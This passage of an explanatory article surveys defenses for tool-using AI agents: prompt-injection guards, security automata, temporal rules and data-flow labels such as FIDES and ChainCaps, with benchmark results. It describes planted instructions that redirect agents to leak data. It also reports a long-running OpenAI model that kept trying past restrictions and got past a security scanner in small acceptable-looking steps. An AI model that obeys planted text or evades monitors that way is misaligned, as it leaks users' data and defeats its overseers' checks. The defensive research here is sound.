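These are serious losses, because combining such things is usually why people want an assistant. Willison himself calls access to private data "one of the most common purposes of tools in the first place". Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that people underestimate how much the problem restricts what agents can be used for.

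Google's assistant Gemini can both browse the web and work with a user's email and files, but Google restricts how it uses these capabilities, according to *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*. Classifiers scan outside content for planted instructions. Because no detector catches every attempt, fixed rules outside the model also restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to, and a separate safety agent is designed to require the user's confirmation before high-impact actions.

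Google is applying the same idea to other companies' agents. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that agents will have to reach Gmail and Google's other office services through Google's own agent servers or command-line tool, and that technical enforcement is due to begin in February 2027. Both the servers and the tool require a user's confirmation before an agent sends an email. The assistant stays useful, and the user has a chance to stop an email prompted by a planted instruction. But confirming takes time, and someone who confirms forty emails a day may stop reading them.

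The limit has to count what an agent receives from other agents as well as its own tools. Otherwise, splitting the tools between two agents could get around it. For example, one agent could browse the web while another handles the files and the email. If the first agent sends the second a summary of a web page, the summary can contain a planted instruction, and the second agent then has all three capabilities again.

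### Safeguards inside agents and between them

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) compared checks inside each agent with checks on the messages between agents. The researchers work at Oracle and built the system they tested.

The local layer consists of three model judges inside the agent's loop. The first checks the user's messages for planted instructions, the second checks tool results for them, and both block what they catch. The third checks whether a tool call that could change something fits the user's request, and prompts for confirmation if it doesn't.

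The system-level layer uses a "charter" for each agent, which describes its role, the messages it may receive and send, and the capabilities it may use. Ordinary code checks which agents may contact each other, the format of each message, and how agents use their capabilities. A model judge checks whether a message's content fits the charters of its sender and receiver. Suppose one agent queries a database and another sends notifications. The code can stop the database agent from contacting the email service directly. The judge can stop a message that asks the notification agent to write to someone the user never named.

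The experiment used six sets of test cases, two with a single agent and four with several agents working together. The sets contained 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks in total. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agents' model, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time without guardrails and 4.8% with both layers. The rate fell from 30.6% to 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9% to 8.8% for Grok-4.3.

The researchers also tested the layers separately with GPT-5.6-Terra. The last column of the table gives their overall attack success rates. The other two columns average their results for the individual test sets, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

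| Safeguards | Single-agent tests | Multi-agent tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 14.0% | 27.1% |
| Local only | 5.3% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| System-level only | 36.2% | 5.1% | 22.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

In the multi-agent tests, the system-level layer provided nearly all the protection, and adding the local layer barely changed the result. The system-level layer looks weak in the overall figures because more than a third of all the attacks come from a single-agent test, OverThink, in which a retrieved document contains a puzzle meant to make the model waste effort. Kachuee and colleagues installed no system-level rules for that test, so the "system-level only" agent was effectively unprotected. A firm with a team of agents would miss many attacks without the system-level layer, though a firm with one agent would gain little from it.

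One recorded run shows why. An agent is working on a quiz for one student when an attacker, posing as a director of e-learning, asks for every student's individual records. The local judges let the request through, and so do the checks in code, because the format and the capability are both permitted. The judge with access to the charter blocks it because it goes beyond what the agent was authorised to do. On their own, the checks in code lowered the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%. Most of the attacks used permitted routes and available tools.

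The system-level results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. A coding agent wrote the charters from each test's documentation and sample cases. In ACIArena, one of the multi-agent tests, the list of prohibited content covered the invented identity and passwords that the attacks tried to extract. In AgentLeak, a privacy test, the software built a new charter for every case from that case's lists of permitted and forbidden fields. Few companies have such a list for each task. The results show that the layer can enforce a detailed policy once somebody has written it, but writing it is often the hard part.

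With both layers together, the success rate on harmless tasks fell only slightly, from 50.0% to 48.4%. Other guards in the comparison reduced it far more. AgentDoG, a model that judges an agent's whole trajectory, cut it to 25.5%. In one case, AgentDoG blocked a web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, so the agent gave no answer.

The comparison also included FIDES, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's steps. Its results give a rough idea of how much such separation lowers task success, though separation isn't the same as removing a capability. Success on harmless tasks fell from 50.0% to 43.3%. Most of the loss came from questions whose answers were in retrieved documents, which counted as untrusted text. Accuracy on those questions dropped from 81.3% to 49.1%.

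A slow check can also let a message through without full screening. MAS-Guard had 45 seconds to process each message in these tests. If that time runs out, the software cancels the remaining checks and lets the message through. Google's sample configuration instead blocks the traffic if the gateway can't reach the judge.

### Which rules a sub-agent inherits

Agents can pass work to sub-agents. Whether a sub-agent works under the same rules as the agent that called it depends on what the software attaches the rules to.

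In OpenAI's SDK, a sub-agent that takes over a task doesn't inherit the first agent's input checks. Tool checks and approvals stay with the tool, so they still apply if the sub-agent uses the same `send_email` tool. If a developer writes a second email tool for the sub-agent and forgets the check, the sub-agent can email anyone. OpenAI also notes that applications built with the SDK don't inherit the automatic reviewer for risky actions in Codex, its agent for programmers.

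Google's gateway applies rules based on the identity of the agent making the call. An administrator can write a rule for one agent or for all of them, so a rule written only for the main assistant won't cover a sub-agent with its own identity. Developers can give an agent this kind of identity and connect it to the gateway only when they deploy it, so an agent deployed without these settings isn't covered by the policies until someone redeploys it. If one central project governs agents in several other projects, only the rules created in the central project apply to those agents.

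MAS-Guard attaches a charter to each registered agent and needs a separate setting for unregistered ones. Kachuee and colleagues isolated unregistered agents in most of their tests, but let them through in ACIArena because the frameworks in that test can create agents under unregistered names. A company whose agents create their own helpers would face the same choice between blocking legitimate helpers and letting some work without a charter.

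Some sub-agents belong to other companies, and the firm can intercept only the messages to and from them. If the office assistant asks an outside travel agent to book a trip and passes on an employee's passport details, the firm's software can inspect the request and the reply but not the outside agent's tool calls, so that agent could email the details to anyone without triggering the firm's rules.

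## Why can permitted calls add up to a forbidden result?

The firm's third rule is that salary data must stay inside the company. Suppose the firm tries to enforce it with checks that each examine one call, without any record of earlier calls. An accountant has the assistant read the salary file, which her job allows. Later in the same session, the assistant emails a client, which the firm also allows. Both calls pass, even though the email may contain salaries. Rewording the checks can't fix this, because whether the email should be allowed depends on what the assistant did earlier.

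### Two calls and four sets

Let r be "read the salary file" and s be "send an email outside the firm". The firm wants to allow r alone, s alone, and s followed by r, since an email already sent can't contain what the assistant reads later. It wants to stop r followed by s.

A check without memory always returns the same result for the same call. Any collection of such checks therefore defines a fixed set of allowed calls, and a sequence is allowed exactly when every call in it is in that set. With two possible calls, there are only four such sets.

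| Allowed calls | r alone | s alone | s then r | r then s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Only r | Goes through | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Only s | Stopped | Goes through | Stopped | Stopped |
| Both | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |
| **What the firm wants** | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | Stopped |

None of the four sets gives the last row. A set that allows r alone and s alone must contain both, so it also allows r followed by s.

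The argument extends to any number of tools. If every call in a forbidden sequence also appears in some permitted sequence, memoryless checks can't allow all the permitted sequences and also stop the forbidden one. Adding more checks doesn't help, however the firm combines their verdicts, because the result still depends only on the current call. A model judge that receives one call at a time has the same problem. If its verdicts vary at random, it can stop more forbidden sequences only by blocking more permitted calls. A judge that lets r and s each through 90% of the time, independently, lets the forbidden pair through 81% of the time and also blocks a tenth of the harmless emails.

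A check on `send_email` can scan the text to distinguish emails that contain salaries from those that don't, but only when the text makes the salary recognizable. Suppose the assistant sends a recruiter an email that reads "The answer is 52". The number might be a street number if the assistant hasn't opened the salary file, but it might be a colleague's pay in thousands if it has. The text is the same in both cases but the right verdict differs, as with the identical booking calls in the proof by Kang and colleagues.

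Rules like this also come up outside confidentiality. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), an agent may send money only to people who appear as senders in the past week's transactions, and only in amounts that appear there. The software can check a payment's recipient and amount against this rule only if it keeps the result of the earlier call that listed the transactions.

It is less clear how many rules need memory in practice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states its rules in a logic that can express order and time, but on the study's recorded runs, five of them depended only on the current call. A check without memory could do very well in such a test simply because the history never changes the verdict.

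### Safety properties and security automata

What the checks lack is state, meaning a record that earlier calls change and later checks consult. The computer scientist Fred B. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies software can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program before a step that would break the policy. He showed that every such policy is a safety property, which means roughly that some specified bad thing never happens. More exactly, it meets three conditions:

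- Whether a run complies depends on that run alone, and not on what the program might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

The firm's rule against r followed by s meets all three. The monitor can recognise the violation from this one run, at the moment the assistant requests s, and the assistant cannot unsend the email later.

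Schneider describes such policies with security automata, simple machines that change state as the program takes steps. His first example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file, so it fits the office assistant almost unchanged.

| Current state | On r | On s | On any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file not read (start) | Allow, and move to "salary file read" | Allow | Allow |
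| Salary file read | Allow | Stop | Allow |

If the assistant sends an email and then reads the file, both calls are allowed. If it reads the file first, the automaton changes state, and the table has a different entry for s in the new state. A memoryless check is equivalent to an automaton with one state, so its verdict on s stays the same for the whole session. Keeping track of which of two states the automaton is in takes one bit of memory.

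Enforcing some safety properties requires unlimited memory. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. He saw no sign that policies in real systems need much storage, but he was writing long before agents could work for days.

The automaton has to receive every event that counts as r or s. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden. If the firm's automaton receives only `read_file` and `send_email` calls, it stays in its starting state while a shell command copies the salary file to a website. The agent must also not be able to change the record. If the firm keeps that one bit in an ordinary file, the agent can reset it with `run_shell`.

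The monitor needs less control over r than over s. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate the actions that a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. They show that a monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure", because it only has to observe the failure, count the time and stop the login. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it can't stop time from passing. So the firm can tolerate a vendor's hosted file reader even if the firm's software is notified of each read only afterwards, provided that the notice arrives before the next email is sent. A hosted page-fetching tool is worse, because the salaries may have left inside a web address before the firm's software is notified.

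Duties are hard to enforce even when a monitor keeps track of earlier actions. In another of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. Basin and colleagues mention later models in which the monitor can also insert its own actions. Such a monitor could send an overdue notice itself.

The automaton also enforces a stricter rule than "salary data stays inside the company." It blocks all outside email once the assistant has read the file, so the assistant can't even confirm a lunch with Harlow. An office that handles payroll every day would run into false blocks like this constantly. The automaton can't enforce the exact rule because whether an email reveals something about salaries depends partly on what the assistant would have written if the salaries had been different, which can't be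 observed in a single run. Schneider points out that monitors said to stop such flows of information actually enforce a stricter policy.

### Tools that pass their own tests

Testing each tool thoroughly isn't enough to avoid this. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, using the example of a calendar agent with three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she already has a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and she agrees. It then emails her colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

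Both tools in this example work as intended, and no attacker is involved. `list_events` returns the titles of the user's appointments, and `send_email` sends the text it receives, so each tool would pass a test on its own. The title becomes a problem only when the model passes it from `list_events` to `send_email`, because the people who may read the calendar are not the same people who may read the email.

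Doshi and colleagues propose looking for such problems with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields that focuses on interactions between parts rather than on broken parts. For the calendar agent, the analysis goes as follows.

1. List the people affected, who are the user and everyone invited to her meetings.
2. List what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak. The others value prompt notice, so another loss is a late update.
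3. Find the behaviour that could cause each loss, such as an email that includes private information.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write requirements. An email about a change should contain no private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly notify everyone invited.
5. Turn the requirements into conditions that software can check. No `send_email` call may contain data that is private from its recipient, and each `update_event` must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

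The two requirements conflict, which examining one tool would not reveal. The agent sends the harmful email because it has a duty to notify people. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative rule that blocks `send_email` after `list_events`, the same two-state automaton described earlier. This rule would prevent the leak, but an agent that has to list events to find the clash could then never send the required notices.

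Adding a tool makes new runs possible, whereas adding a monitor can only remove runs. Schneider shows that monitors running side by side therefore enforce all of their policies together. The office assistant's four tools can follow one another in 16 ordered pairs, and a fifth tool, even a faultless one, would raise that to 25.

Doshi and colleagues checked their conditions by modelling the calendar agent in Alloy, a language whose software searches every possible run up to a chosen length. The software quickly found runs that leaked private data when the policies were absent, but found none when they were applied. The policies still allowed useful runs, such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying people. These results support the design, but they come from a model of three tools whose behaviour the researchers defined, and the software to intercept a real agent's calls had not yet been built.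 The analysis also relies on someone thinking of each loss. Doshi and colleagues recommend it for agents with one narrow job, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

### Workflows in which every call passes

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested what happens when a system has rules for single calls but none for combinations. In their main example, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Both tools pass a check before the agent may use them, because neither one can both read sensitive records and send data out. When the agent runs, the task also permits each call. A further rule denies the workflow, which in plain words is:

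deny, if a sensitive read comes before an external update and no exception permits the transfer.

They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps, and enforced the same policy in three ways, using logical rules, ordinary code and a language model. All three versions gave the right verdict in all 20. Then they removed the rules about combinations of calls from the ordinary code. That version still judged all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but it wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 multi-step ones. As the proof predicts, judging every single call correctly was not enough to block the forbidden sequences.

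The language model failed differently. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules from its prompt but kept the same facts about the tools, it blocked four permitted scenarios and allowed a forbidden one. So it did not work out the firm's policy from the facts alone.

They acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores show that the software works as intended but show little about how it would handle workflows they didn't think of. The rule as printed also tests only the order of the calls, so it would deny a GitHub update that contains nothing from the database, much as the firm's automaton blocks the lunch email.

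Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, looked for such cases in a larger set of tasks, using AI agents that do scientific research. The monitor in an earlier system, SafeScientist, examines tool calls one at a time. The researchers collected the 80 tasks in which this monitor approved every call but GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the whole sequence unsafe. These tasks averaged 3.5 calls each. The researchers' own verifier, a model judge that receives each proposed call together with all the earlier ones, flagged at least one call before it ran in 63 of the 80 tasks (78.8%).

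The verifier answers three questions and adds up a risk score:

score = 0.4 (if the request is harmful) + 0.4 (if the calls are dangerous in combination) + 0 to 0.2 (for the call by itself)

The verifier blocks a call that scores above 0.5 and has the call modified if it scores from 0.4 to 0.5. A harmless-looking request made up of individually safe calls can score at most 0.4, so the verifier can steer the agent towards something safer but never blocks the call. Blocking and modification both count as detections.

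One of the 17 misses resembles the office assistant's problem. Asked to audit access to an institution's data, the agent fetched the staff directory, then the employees' publications and grants, then their salary bands. Together these make a sensitive profile of each person. The verifier scored the sequence zero. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that they had tuned the verifier to the patterns of laboratory work. It caught only 9 of the 14 cases in information science.

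Some of the 80 cases may not need a rule about sequences. In a chemistry example, the second call already names the restricted compound, so a better check on that call alone could have stopped it. When the researchers gave the question about combinations no weight, the share of safe tool calls fell from 92.5% to 86.0%, still well above SafeScientist's 78.1%. Memory therefore accounts for only part of the improvement over SafeScientist.

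### Labels from a model

The number 80 depends on GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o saw each whole sequence and flagged cases that a monitor checking single calls did not. The labels don't show that anyone would have been harmed. They also don't prove that seeing the whole sequence caused the disagreement, because GPT-4o and the monitor had different instructions.

Swaminathan and colleagues compared the judge with human labels informally, on 60 tasks. The correlation was about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science, and they give no figure for information science, which includes the salary case. They say a proper study would need expert annotators and a second judge. They also chose every task in their benchmark for its risk, so the 78.8% does not measure how often the verifier would interrupt ordinary research.

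Ravindran and Deochake decided beforehand which workflows their policy forbids, so their labels don't depend on a model's judgement. But their test can't show whether the policy covers the right dangers.

### Monitoring a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. Older models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it got past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access to the model.

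Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. Schneider's automaton needs someone to specify in advance which events matter, whereas this monitor is meant to identify the outcome a sequence of actions is leading towards, even if nobody has listed that sequence, which requires judgement.

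OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. Because the replays drew on known failures and OpenAI had changed several things at once, the results don't show how much the monitor contributed. At the time of writing, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

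When the monitor finds something suspicious, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

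## How can a rule cover a whole workflow?

OpenAI's monitor relies on a model to judge where a sequence of actions is heading. If a firm can state its rule in advance, ordinary code can check the rule instead, as long as the code keeps the right record of the session. "An email with an attachment needs a person's approval" is a temporal rule, which governs what must or must not come before an action. Code can check it using a list of past calls. "Salary data stays inside the company" is a data-flow rule, which governs how information moves from its source to its destination. To check it, the code has to record where the text of each email came from.

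### Rules about order

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a small language for temporal rules. P and Q in the table stand for calls to named tools.

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(P, Q) | Every P needs an earlier Q |
| After(P, Q) | Every P needs a later Q |
| Seq(P, Q) | The session must contain a P followed by a Q |
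| Forall(P) | Every P must meet a condition |
| Exists(P) | At least one P must meet a condition |

All five forms can include conditions on the arguments, and a rule's author can join them with "and", "or" and "not". A condition can also use the output of an earlier call or look up a fact in a tool's records. In the paper's example, an online shop's agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer owns the order. Without the last condition, a customer could identify herself truthfully and then get the details of someone else's order.

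Suppose the office assistant has an extra tool, `approve_file`, which shows a file to a manager and returns the manager's answer. In Agent-C's language, the attachment rule would look roughly like this:

```
Before(send_email(attachment = a), a != "none",
       f:approve_file(file = b),
       b == a && output(f) == "approved")
```

1. Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, a formal language with "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Here t and t′ are positions in the sequence of calls:

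   ∀t [ `send_email` with attachment a at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( `approve_file` for a at t′, with the output "approved" ) ]

2. The model proposes a call. Agent-C adds it to the trace, which holds the inputs and outputs of all earlier calls and any facts looked up in the tools' records.
3. A program called Z3, which works out whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, checks whether the session could still end in a way that satisfies every rule. If it could, the call runs.
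4. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open model, Agent-C can go back to the beginning of the tool's name and make the same choice less likely. This is a form of constrained generation, which steers a model's output while the model is producing it. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt them again from the start.
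5. After a set number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the conversation so the model can try another approach.

If the model tries to send the March report without approval, Agent-C discards the email, because the approval must come first and no later call can change that. One approval satisfies the rule for the rest of the session, though, even if the file changes afterwards. To prevent that, the firm would have to compare the file's version as well as its name.

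Rules that require a later action are still hard to enforce. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", the agent could still close the file at any point before the session ends, so Agent-C lets it continue. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session with an error but doesn't close the file.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a session that has complied with the rules so far will still comply after any tool call Agent-C returns. The proof assumes that no other program changes the tools' records during the check. They tested Agent-C on 115 τ-bench tasks for a shop's agent and 50 for an airline's. The table also includes AgentSpec, described earlier, and DynaGuard, a model judge that received the policy in English. "Completed" counts only tasks that the agent finished without breaking a rule.

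| Model | Guardrail | Shop: complied | Shop: completed | Airline: complied | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
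| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | None | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures are expected from the proof, so the completion rates are more informative. Agent-C raised the small open model's completion rate a great deal in the shop, but it raised the stronger models' rates by only 2 to 5 percentage points. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B. The researchers also wrote 17 hostile scenarios for each business. Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden action in 29% of the shop's scenarios without a guardrail, and in none of them with Agent-C.

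These tests include rules that require the customer's consent, which Kang and colleagues showed a guard can't check from the call alone. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's consent in the trace. But if the agent decides when to call that tool, the rule ensures only that the agent recorded consent, and an agent that misreads the chat could record consent the customer never gave.

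Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds without a guardrail to 480. Prompting again from the start is less efficient than backtracking. With the smaller Qwen3-8B in the shop, it raised average output per run from 359 to 600 tokens (word fragments) and lowered completion from 42.1% to 36.5%. Writing the rules may be easier than it looks, because rules that Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the shop's policy gave the same results as hand-written ones in the one test of this.

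If the firm wrote its salary rule in Agent-C as a rule about the order of calls, it would again get Fred B. Schneider's two-state automaton, which blocks even an email to Harlow about lunch. To allow that email, the firm's software has to track where the salary data goes rather than the order of calls.

### Labels that follow data

Data-flow rules rely on labels that stay with data as software copies or transforms it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two most common kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. Costa, Köpf and colleagues use both in FIDES, the system from the earlier MAS-Guard comparison (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

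When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A trusted, secret file combined with an untrusted, public web page gives an untrusted, secret text. A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read the data, and then the result keeps only the readers that both lists share:

{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Harlow} = {Ben, Chloe}

FIDES checks the labels just before a tool runs. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

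- A call with consequences may run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments come from trusted data.
- A call that sends information may run only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to email the salary file to a stranger. The page is untrusted, so the first policy blocks the email even if the model tries to follow the instruction. The second policy also blocks it, because the stranger isn't on the file's list of readers. With only the second policy, an attacker couldn't obtain the salaries but could still make the assistant send a public document to the wrong person. An employee could still send the salaries to a client on purpose if only the first policy were in place.

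Labels are harder to use with a language model because anything in its context could have influenced any word it writes. The software therefore has to give the model's output the strictest combination of all the labels in the context. Once the salary file is in the context, labels alone cause the same false block as the two-state automaton.

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the model that plans the agent's steps. The idea comes from a design Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise a letter from Harlow and send the summary to Ben.

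1. The assistant calls `read_file`. The letter is untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable (a named slot in memory) and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model has a second, "quarantined" model summarise the contents. The quarantined model has no tools, and FIDES stores its summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
3. The planning model calls `send_email` with Ben's address and the name of the second variable. FIDES inserts the summary just before the call runs.

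The recipient comes only from the employee's request, so the firm can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body of the email. An instruction hidden in the letter could spoil the summary but couldn't redirect the email. If FIDES hides the salary file in the same way, the planning model can still write to Harlow about lunch, because the salaries never entered its context.

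Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the hidden data to choose its next step. It can ask the quarantined model whether the letter requests a meeting and require a yes or no. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to the label, so that a policy can let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on an untrusted paragraph. When the data is secret, deliberately loosening a restriction like this is called declassification.

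FIDES controls direct flows of data but doesn't prevent every inference an observer could make. Someone who can see which tools the assistant calls might learn something about the salaries, even if no call contains a figure. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this would essentially mean banning every call with public effects after a call that may read secrets, which is the same rule the automaton enforces.

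The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. The table shows the number of successful attacks, excluding cases they considered wrongly scored, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
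| Label checks, nothing hidden | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from 84% to 42% with label checks alone and to 50% with FIDES, so hiding data recovered 8 of the 42 points lost. OpenAI's o1 used the variables better than GPT-4o and completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41%. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones may lose less. But many of the banking failures were by design. Some tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks because a planted instruction would look the same.

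The zero-attack result also depended on knowing where attacks could appear. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to decide which fields to mark without a list of future attacks. The results also don't cover the whole design, because the tested version hid only untrusted data, not secrets, and didn't restrict the quarantined model's answers to fixed types.

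In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. One report contains a planted instruction to read a file of passwords and post them as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but blocks the public comment because the file's contents are private. It can also send the blocked call to a person for approval.

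### Budgets for each destination

The label "secret" doesn't specify where a piece of data may go. The firm might let its assistant show salaries to the accountant and email them to the director, but not put them on a website. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each piece of data a budget, the set of sinks it may still reach. Each sink combines an operation with a scope, such as sending email to addresses inside the firm.

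ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It needs a manifest, or description, for each tool. The manifest sets the budget of data from each source, Init(o), and an upper limit on the budget of the tool's output, Pass(t). When tool t uses the values x₁ to xₖ to produce a new value y, ChainCaps applies the transfer rule:

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

The new value can go only where the tool and all the inputs allow. Before a call that has an effect, ChainCaps works out from the arguments a which sink the call needs, Req(t, a), and which values contributed to those arguments, D(a). The call may run only if

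Req(t, a) ∈ ⋂ B(x), taken over every x in D(a)

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to compare the firm's salaries with the industry average and email the comparison to Harlow. The firm has added a `summarize` tool. Let d stand for displaying text to the employee, i for email inside the firm, and e for external email.

1. `fetch_url` returns a page of industry averages. It is public, so B(page) = {d, i, e}.
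2. `read_file` returns the salaries. The firm has set B(salaries) = {d, i}.
3. `summarize` combines them. The tool itself imposes no limit, so Pass(summarize) = {d, i, e} and

   B(summary) = {d, i, e} ∩ {d, i, e} ∩ {d, i} = {d, i}

4. The assistant calls `send_email` with Harlow's address. The call needs e, which isn't in {d, i}, so ChainCaps blocks it.
5. If the assistant sends the summary to the firm's director instead, the call needs i, and ChainCaps allows it.

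The budget would stay the same or shrink even if the assistant translated the summary, rounded the figures or replaced every digit with a word, so the result doesn't depend on whether the summary still contains recognisable salaries.

Jiang and colleagues prove this in general with what they call the non-amplification theorem. Let O(a) be all the sources that contributed to the arguments of an allowed call, directly or through other values. If nobody has declassified anything, then

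Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every source o in O(a)

The proof follows from the transfer rule. Every value from a source starts with that source's budget, and each later step takes an intersection, which can remove a sink but never add one. Any sink in the final budget was therefore in the budget of every source. If the manifests are correct and the data moves only through calls the proxy can observe, no chain of calls can give the salary file a permission it lacked at the start.

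If the firm does want to send the summary to an outside auditor, ChainCaps accepts a signed token that authorises the exception. The token works once, for one destination and data with one particular history, so the agent can't reuse it to send the salaries to Harlow.

The experiment used 82 tasks: 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks. Each of five models did every task three times with ChainCaps and three times without, for 2,460 runs. Without ChainCaps, all the models completed every harmless task.

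| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

The attacks that still succeeded were mostly cases where the proxy couldn't follow the data, such as when an agent writes a script that runs later or passes data between programs inside one shell command. In a separate test, removing the transfer rule's intersection lowered the share of blocked attacks by 17 percentage points. The checks typically delay each call by 0.13 milliseconds.

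The researchers built the 82 tasks themselves and focused on harmful combinations of calls, so the figures don't show how often such attacks would succeed in an ordinary office. ChainCaps also blocked all 46 attacks they adapted from other people's benchmarks. That is better evidence that the method generalises, though the researchers tested these attacks by replaying recordings.

Jiang and colleagues also used recordings to compare ChainCaps with rival methods. ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of GPT-5.1's attack runs, a version of FIDES blocked 16.1%, and a version of PFI, which isolates individual tool calls, blocked 10.1%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 168 attack runs per model, which probably includes runs where the model never tried the forbidden step, so ChainCaps didn't necessarily miss the other 40%. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues modelled only the core rule of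 each rival instead of running the full systems. Their version of FIDES used a single scale of sensitivity, whereas Costa and colleagues also describe lists of permitted readers, which can distinguish between recipients. The comparison therefore supports budgets over simple labels, but doesn't show that ChainCaps is better than the full FIDES system.

### One policy for the whole session

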